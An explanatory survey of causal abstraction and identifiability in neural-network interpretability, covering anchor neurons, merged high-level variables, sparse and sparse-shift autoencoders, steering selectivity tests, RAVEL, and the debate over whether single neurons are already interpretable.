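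For example, suppose factor F summarises neurons a₁ and a₂ and influences b₁ and b₂, while factor G summarises a₂ and a₃ and influences b₂ and b₃. The table shows which neurons affect which.

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | yes | yes | no |
| a₂ | yes | yes | yes |
| a₃ | no | yes | yes |

Here a₁ feeds only into F, so its row lists exactly what F influences, and the row for a₃ likewise lists what G influences. Saulus and colleagues call such neurons anchors. The row for a₂ combines the other two, which shows that a₂ is not an anchor. If every factor has at least one anchor among its inputs and one among its outputs, the graph determines all the links to and from the factors, but not the factors' names. This works without knowing in advance which neurons are anchors. The sparse VAE relied on a similar idea, but its anchors were measurements that respond to a single factor.

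Saulus and colleagues prove that the factors in such a system form a causal abstraction of the neurons. This abstraction is looser than a constructive one because a neuron such as a₂ can belong to two factors, so the factors do not partition the neurons. With this looser abstraction, fixing one neuron usually does not set a factor's value. If we hold a₁ constant, F still varies with a₂, so a hard intervention on a neuron becomes a soft one on the factor. Each factor's values are identifiable only up to an invertible rescaling, which is linear if every factor is a linear function of its inputs.

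Their method fits the graph and the mechanisms together, using data with and without interventions. On simulated systems where at least one set of mechanisms was linear, the average MCC was 0.83. In one of these settings, with 64 variables and six factors, it was 0.93 but fell to between 0.64 and 0.69 when they randomly rotated either the true or the learned factors. So the method found the individual factors and not just the space they span.

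They also applied the method to five small networks trained to decide whether a number is divisible by 6. The natural algorithm checks divisibility by 2 and by 3. The method extracted three factors from each network's 96 activations. On a score that also detects nonlinear dependence, these factors matched the expected concepts at 0.72 on average, while irrelevant concepts, such as divisibility by 7, scored 0.07. One factor had a correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2.

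The evidence for a separate check on divisibility by 3 is much weaker. Its score was 0.32, compared with 0.55 for divisibility by 6. Among whole numbers, divisibility by 3 and divisibility by 6 are correlated at 0.63, so a factor that partly tracked the network's answer could reach 0.32 even if the network made no separate check. The irrelevant concepts cannot reveal this problem because they are unrelated to the answer. Saulus and colleagues did not test whether changing a factor changes the network's output as predicted. The method also requires the number of factors as an input.

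### Merging values that have different effects

High-level variables usually merge many low-level states, and this works only if the merged states have the same effects. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) builds abstractions by grouping variables and then grouping their values. In one example, the carbohydrates, fat and protein in a meal become a single variable, calories. Nine grams of carbohydrate and four grams of fat each contain 36 calories, so the abstraction treats them as the same value. If the two affect body weight differently, eating 36 calories has no single effect on body weight.

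The abstraction that kept only which of two numbers was larger failed for this reason.

In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025), Xia and Bareinboim show how to use such an abstraction anyway. They consider two cheap insurance plans and one expensive plan. Under the first cheap plan, the insurer approves a claim with probability 0.9, and under the second with probability 0.1. Company A sells the good cheap plan four times as often as the bad one, and company B does the reverse. Instead of asking what "the" cheap plan does, Xia and Bareinboim treat "give someone a cheap plan" as a random choice between the two, in the proportions that each company normally sells them. For company A, the probability of approval is then

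0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74,

and for company B it is 0.26. A hard intervention on the high-level variable has become a soft intervention on the real plan.

Merging also changes the causal graph. In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the plan. In the merged model, the two companies have different approval rates for the same value, "cheap", so the graph needs a direct arrow from company to approval. Xia and Bareinboim give rules for adding every such arrow and prove that the resulting graph represents exactly the constraints that still hold. In a test with coloured images of digits, more data reduced the error of a model with the extra arrow, but a model without it kept giving wrong answers.

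The merged effect is less stable than an ordinary mechanism. If company A starts selling more of the bad plan, the effect of its cheap plans changes even though neither plan has changed. In a neural network, the measured effect of a merged variable would likewise depend on which source inputs a researcher uses for the swaps.

### Is there a true high-level model?

Unlike a simulator, a trained network has no list of true factors to compare with the learned coordinates. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* points out that in interpretability the low-level model is fully known, but it is a program trained for some task rather than an approximation of the truth about the world. In causal representation learning, even the number of variables may be unknown, although the data came from some real process.

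So a network's variables need not match the world's factors. A network that only has to report whether the lamp is left of its shadow can use the single number z₁ − z₂, and an accurate abstraction would then have one variable for the difference. The network would fail a test for the two separate positions. Another network might store the lamp's exact position in a coordinate that no later layer uses. That coordinate would raise the MCC but would not help explain the output.

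Several algorithms can also be correct for the same network. The adding network matches an algorithm that computes a + b and then adds c, as well as one that has no intermediate variable. The more detailed algorithm predicts the results of more interventions, but the simpler one is still correct.

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* proposes a stricter standard than agreement under interventions alone. The standard would also require each step of the algorithm to correspond to particular components of the network. How often real examples would meet it is not yet known.

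## Do features found inside language models act as separate causal factors?

Distributed alignment search needs a researcher to propose the variables. This is hard to do for a large language model, so many researchers use an unsupervised method to find them instead. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to extract many interpretable features from a small one-layer language model. A feature is one coordinate in a learned description of the model's activations, and ideally it tracks one concept, such as the past tense.

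This question resembles the problem of the lamp and its shadow. The concepts in a text correspond to the latent factors, the activations to the image, and the language model to the mixing function. If the features are separate causal factors, changing one feature should change the tense of a sentence without affecting its sentiment.

### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

An SAE turns an activation vector x into a longer feature vector f, then tries to rebuild x from it:

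f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum of the directions of the active features. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i |f_i|,

which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps most features at zero. A Top-K SAE instead keeps the k largest features and sets the rest to zero.

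Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that without such a penalty, the features would be open to the same invertible mixing as the coordinates of other unsupervised models. The penalty excludes many of these mixtures, but it can also favour the wrong features. Suppose "science" and "positive sentiment" are represented by perpendicular directions of length 1 in the activations, and a cheerful sentence about science has their sum as its activation vector. An SAE with one feature per concept sets both features to 1, so its penalty is 2λ. An SAE with an extra feature for "positive science", whose direction also has length 1 and lies halfway between the other two, can rebuild the same vector by setting that feature alone to √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ.

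Both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly, and the second has the lower loss. But its "science" feature does not activate on cheerful sentences about science, so switching that feature off would not remove science from the model's representation of those sentences.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues note that different sets of sparse features can reach similar losses, so a low loss does not show that a method has found the model's own concepts. Readable features don't show this either. Researchers often ask a language model to describe when a feature is active and test whether the description predicts its activity on new text, but such descriptions can score well even on random structure.

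### Autoencoders trained on differences

Sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), which Shruti Joshi and colleagues introduced in 2025, use pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. The input is Δz, the difference between the two texts' activation vectors, and the encoder and decoder are linear apart from constant terms. Training minimises the error in reconstructing Δz while limiting the sum of the absolute values of the code's coordinates, averaged over the pairs. Ideally the limit would apply to the number of nonzero coordinates, but gradient descent can't optimise a count directly.

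Differences help for the same reason as before-and-after pictures of the lamp. If only the tense changes, the difference has one nonzero entry along the true axes and two along axes rotated by 45 degrees. If tense and sentiment change by the same amount, the reverse is true, so the data must include enough pairs in which the concepts change separately.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues describe the resulting guarantee that, with sufficiently diverse changes, an SSAE recovers the concepts that vary in the data, up to order and scale, even if the number of concepts is unknown. But if sentiment and topic change together in every pair, the guarantee doesn't cover them separately. If they always change in the same proportion, one coordinate is enough to describe both. If the proportion varies, every difference needs two nonzero coordinates whichever axes we choose, so we can't identify the right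 axes by counting nonzero coordinates.

### A test with four concepts at once

Most steering studies change one concept and check whether the model's output changes as intended. Mueller and colleagues also measured what else changed. They used an artificial grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each with labels for four concepts:

- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
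- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other).

For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is in the active voice and present tense, has positive sentiment, and is about science. In some versions of the training data, positive sentiment and science occurred together more often than they would by chance.

They studied two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and compared several kinds of SAE with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the labels. For the SSAEs, they paired sentences at random. If the labels are evenly distributed, the sentences in a pair differ in about 2.4 of the four concepts on average, and only about 15% of pairs differ in exactly one.

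Mueller and colleagues first looked for the single feature that correlated best with each concept. Probes did better than all the unsupervised methods until the correlation between the concepts reached about 0.9. Among the unsupervised methods, SSAEs and Top-K SAEs did best. The SSAEs' mean correlation coefficient stayed steady even when the concepts were most strongly correlated, where one might expect the guarantee to fail. This may be because sentiment still varied freely outside science in the sampling scheme they describe, so the two concepts did not have to change together in every pair.

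The features scored high on disentanglement, meaning that most of them helped to predict only one concept. Simple predictors could also recover every concept from the features almost perfectly. But the features scored low on completeness, because most concepts were spread over many features. Probes generally improved little beyond about ten features, though with ReLU SAEs they were still improving at 50.

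The high disentanglement scores may overstate how well the SAE separates the concepts. An SAE has far more features than there are concepts here, and the study of metrics that used the resistor example found that extra coordinates can raise this score even when the concepts are mixed.

### Steering one concept and moving others

Mueller and colleagues then intervened on the feature that correlated best with a concept, setting it to five times its highest value on the training data and decoding the result. They added back the SAE's original reconstruction error so that only the edit could change the model's behaviour. A probe on the model's last layer measured how far the edit moved the log-odds of every concept value.

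Two scores summarise the effects:

selectivity = (effect of a feature on its own concept) / (sum of its effects on other concepts)
independence = (effect of a concept's own feature on it) / (sum of the effects of other concepts' features on it).

Each effect is measured by its absolute size. Changes to other values of the same concept don't count as side effects, since making a sentence more positive should make it less negative. A selectivity of 1 means the edit changes its target as much as it changes all the unrelated values combined. The table gives averages for weakly and strongly correlated training data.

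| SAE | Correlation | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Gemma | Selectivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

The edits pushed their targets in the right direction, but they also moved unrelated values. Positive sentiment has eight of these (two for voice, two for tense and four for domain), so a selectivity of 0.25 means that editing sentiment moves each of the eight, on average, half as far as it moves sentiment. Some features did much better than average, and SSAEs produced both the highest selectivity (1.29) and the highest independence (1.67).

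Mueller and colleagues thought that editing one feature might not change its target concept enough, because the concepts were spread over many features. They did not expect the large effects they found on unrelated concepts. Correlated training data can't be the main explanation for these effects, because the scores were often no better when the correlation was weak.

Another possible cause is that the features that detect a concept in the input differ from those that control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the test with features chosen for their estimated effect on the output. The edits became much stronger, but selectivity and independence generally fell slightly.

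They also checked whether edits interfere with each other, by steering two features separately, adding up the effects, and comparing the sum with the effect of steering both at once. The sum predicted the combined effect with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00. This additivity makes combined edits predictable, but each edit may still change more than one concept. Suppose one edit raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 2 and of past tense by 1, and another raises them by 0.5 and 3. Together they raise them by 2.5 and 4, so the effects add exactly even though each edit changes both concepts.

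For the SSAEs, additivity may reflect the experimental setup rather than the language model. Mueller and colleagues trained them on the last layer, which is also where the probe is applied. Each edit adds a multiple of a fixed direction to the activations, and the probe's log-odds are a linear function of those activations, so the effects have to add up. The near-perfect additivity of the other SAEs is more informative because they act on a middle layer, and later layers could have produced interactions.

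The experiment shows that high disentanglement scores don't guarantee selective steering. It used small models, four simple concepts and an artificial grammar, and it set features to values far above their normal range, so it doesn't measure how often steering fails in larger models on ordinary text.

### Changing one fact about a city

Jing Huang and colleagues published a similar test for facts, RAVEL, in 2024. It measures whether we can change one attribute of a city in a language model, such as its country, continent, language or time zone, without changing the others. For example, we might run the model on a prompt about Paris, copy in the supposed country feature from a prompt about Tokyo, and ask for the country. The model should now answer Japan, but it should still answer French when asked about the language.

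The test averages two scores. One is the share of swaps that change the target attribute as intended, and the other is the share that preserve the remaining attributes. Both are necessary, because copying everything from Tokyo would change the country every time and doing nothing would preserve the language every time. Either strategy would average about one half in the ideal case.

On Llama-2-7B, the best method was a version of distributed alignment search trained on both requirements at once, and SAEs did worse. A later study of GPT-2 small tested whether a city's country could be separated from its continent. Four publicly available SAEs had difficulty matching even a selection of ordinary neurons, and all four performed far worse than distributed alignment search.

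The better method had an advantage because it was trained with labels for the attributes and examples of successful swaps. Its success shows that a fairly selective subspace exists for at least some attributes. The SAEs' weaker results therefore mean that a search for sparse features did not find the best place to separate these facts, not that the model stores them all in one inseparable block. *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a similar result from AxBench, a steering benchmark on which SAEs did worse than simple baselines.

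### Looking for subspaces instead of single features

If a concept takes up ten features, it may be better to look for the whole group. Without using labels, Xinting Huang and Michael Hahn (2025) divide the activation space into perpendicular subspaces. They choose the division so that, within each subspace, the activations for different inputs lie as close as possible to their nearest neighbours.

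To see why this might work, suppose a model stores two variables with ten possible values each. If each variable has its own subspace, the activations in each subspace cluster around ten points, and most inputs have close neighbours. A subspace that mixes the two variables may have 100 clusters, so the same number of inputs is spread more thinly. Huang and Hahn found that their subspaces were strongly connected to the variables in known circuits of GPT-2. In models with about 2 billion parameters, they found separate subspaces for information from the prompt and for facts learned in training.

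Block-sparse featurizers, the subject of work by Fel and colleagues in 2026, apply sparsity to blocks of coordinates instead of single ones. A standard penalty of this kind adds up the lengths of the blocks,

Σ_k ‖f[k]‖,

where f[k] contains the coordinates of block k. Rotating the coordinates inside a block doesn't change its length, so the penalty can help to select blocks but not the axes inside them. This suits concepts that need several dimensions. The days of the week, for example, could lie on a circle, which a two-dimensional block can represent as a whole. An ordinary SAE might cut the circle into several features.

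Joshi, Mueller and colleagues suggest that finding the right block may be enough for steering, but that editing a particular piece of knowledge requires individual factors. The earlier theorem on blocks supports this, since changing coordinates inside a block does no harm if one always edits the whole block. But neither close neighbours nor block sparsity measures how an edit affects the model's output, so these methods need the same tests for side effects as ordinary SAEs.

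### Do interpretability claims need identifiability?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue that much of the confusion comes from vague claims. They want researchers to state which quantity they are estimating, which interventions define it, and which alternative explanations the evidence leaves open. They separate claims into three levels, which they illustrate with a model's refusal of harmful requests:

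1. Association: can one predict from the activations whether the model will refuse?
2. Intervention: does changing the activations change how often it refuses?
3. Counterfactual: for a particular prompt on which the model complied, would a certain change in its activations have made it refuse?

Evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at a higher one. A probe that predicts refusal shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. A steering vector that causes refusal can control the output, but it may mix refusal with other concepts, and other vectors may work equally well.

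The third level is easier to reach for neural networks than for patients in a medical trial, because a researcher can run the same prompt again with a chosen edit. But the rerun can't show which concept the edit changed. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues compare this with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always vary together in the data, nobody can tell from that data which of them a feature stands for.

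They ran a pilot study of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers to see how common such mismatches are. The wording of 53.5% of the claims could suggest a higher level than the method supports. The gap was one level in 41.1% of the claims, as when researchers replace some activations and then describe "the circuit" for a task. It was two levels in 12.4%, as when researchers say a model "encodes" something because a probe succeeded.

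The percentage depends heavily on how one reads such words. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the main classifications under human supervision. When the same model repeated the task with a fixed prompt, it found a gap in only 41.9% of claims, and the seven models that classified every claim found gaps in 34.4% to 65.6%. These models' agreement on the level of the wording was 0.56, where 1 is perfect, below the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance. People checked only part of the data, and the researchers did not use a formal sampling plan to choose the papers.

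The coding rules also treat "encodes" as a claim at the highest level, though many researchers use it to mean only that one can read the information off the activations. The paper's checklist for authors classifies "X encodes Y" as association. When the researchers recoded claims whose gap depended only on such conventions, the share fell to 47.0%. They say the pilot measures the risk of misreading, not whether the findings are wrong.

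### The pragmatic objection

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, and colleagues argued in 2025 that interpretability researchers should worry less about recovering the true internal variables. As Joshi, Mueller and colleagues summarise the argument, researchers should pick a measurable task where success would bring them closer to their ultimate goal, and judge methods by the model's behaviour on that task. Reconstruction error, sparsity and readable descriptions would then matter only if they help with the task.

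The reply is that success on a test task is useful only if it carries over to the real goal. Two methods can do equally well on the test but differ elsewhere, because one relies on the intended concept and the other on something that happened to accompany it. Probes trained on SAE features, for example, have failed when the distribution of inputs changed. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues think identifiability would make such failures predictable. If sentiment and topic always varied together in the training data, one should expect failures on texts where they vary separately.

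This is a good argument for thinking about identifiability, but a weaker one for requiring it. A pragmatist can collect texts in which sentiment and topic vary separately and test the method on them without proving a theorem. A theorem can also give false confidence if its assumptions fail or if it guarantees something other than what the user needs. The SSAEs had an identifiability guarantee, yet on Gemma they were less selective than Top-K SAEs, which had none. Identifiability theory is more useful for deciding which variation to collect and test than for replacing the tests.

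### Do single neurons already have one job?

In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, questioned whether learned features are necessary at all. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers had misread the evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks that it detects a V shape. Other neurons seem to have expanded from one concept to related ones during training, such as one that detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

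In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron can have one job when it is positive and another when it is negative. The figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and what qualifies as one job. An earlier project of Cammarata's found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in a different model, and thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* against comparing the two figures directly. For the older model, GPT-2 XL, the Hindustan Times reports a new estimate of about 70%, from a sample of 500 neurons.

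Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning and that several of its examples still mix concepts. He also worries, the Hindustan Times reports, that explaining part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, since a harmless-looking neuron might do something quite different in combination with others.

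Two follow-ups appeared in November 2026. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, conclude that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. In one model, keeping only the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the selected parts of each layer raised the loss by 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or part of a word) fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. So even if larger models have clearer neurons, explaining a single output may require covering many more of them.

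A neuron with a single function also does not necessarily give selective control over the model. The audits mostly examine what activates a neuron, whereas a steering test measures what changes when someone sets its value. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) comes closer to a steering test by examining what each neuron adds to the output. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, although the two inputs have little else in common. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. However, making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so a researcher would still have to edit a group of them.
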